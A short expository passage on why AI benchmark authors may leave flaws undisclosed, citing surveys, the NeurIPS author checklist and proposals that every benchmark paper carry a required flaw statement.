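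Authors may also fear that reviewers will reject a paper that admits to flaws. None of the four surveys compares the acceptance rates of papers that do and don't disclose them, so the size of any penalty is unknown. But leaving the information out seems to carry little risk. Almost half of the papers in Bean and colleagues' survey gave no evidence that their benchmark was valid, and leading conferences had still accepted them.

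Conference rules give some protection to authors who disclose flaws. *ACED-Bench* (2026) reprints the checklist that authors submit to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. According to the checklist, reviewers will look badly on a paper whose main claims don't reflect its results and scope, which gives authors a reason to state flaws openly. NeurIPS also instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. Some reviewers may do so anyway, so requiring a flaw statement with every benchmark would protect authors better. An author who reported a 6-point bias would then be competing with others who had to report theirs. Bean and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which authors publish a completed checklist and explain each item they skipped.
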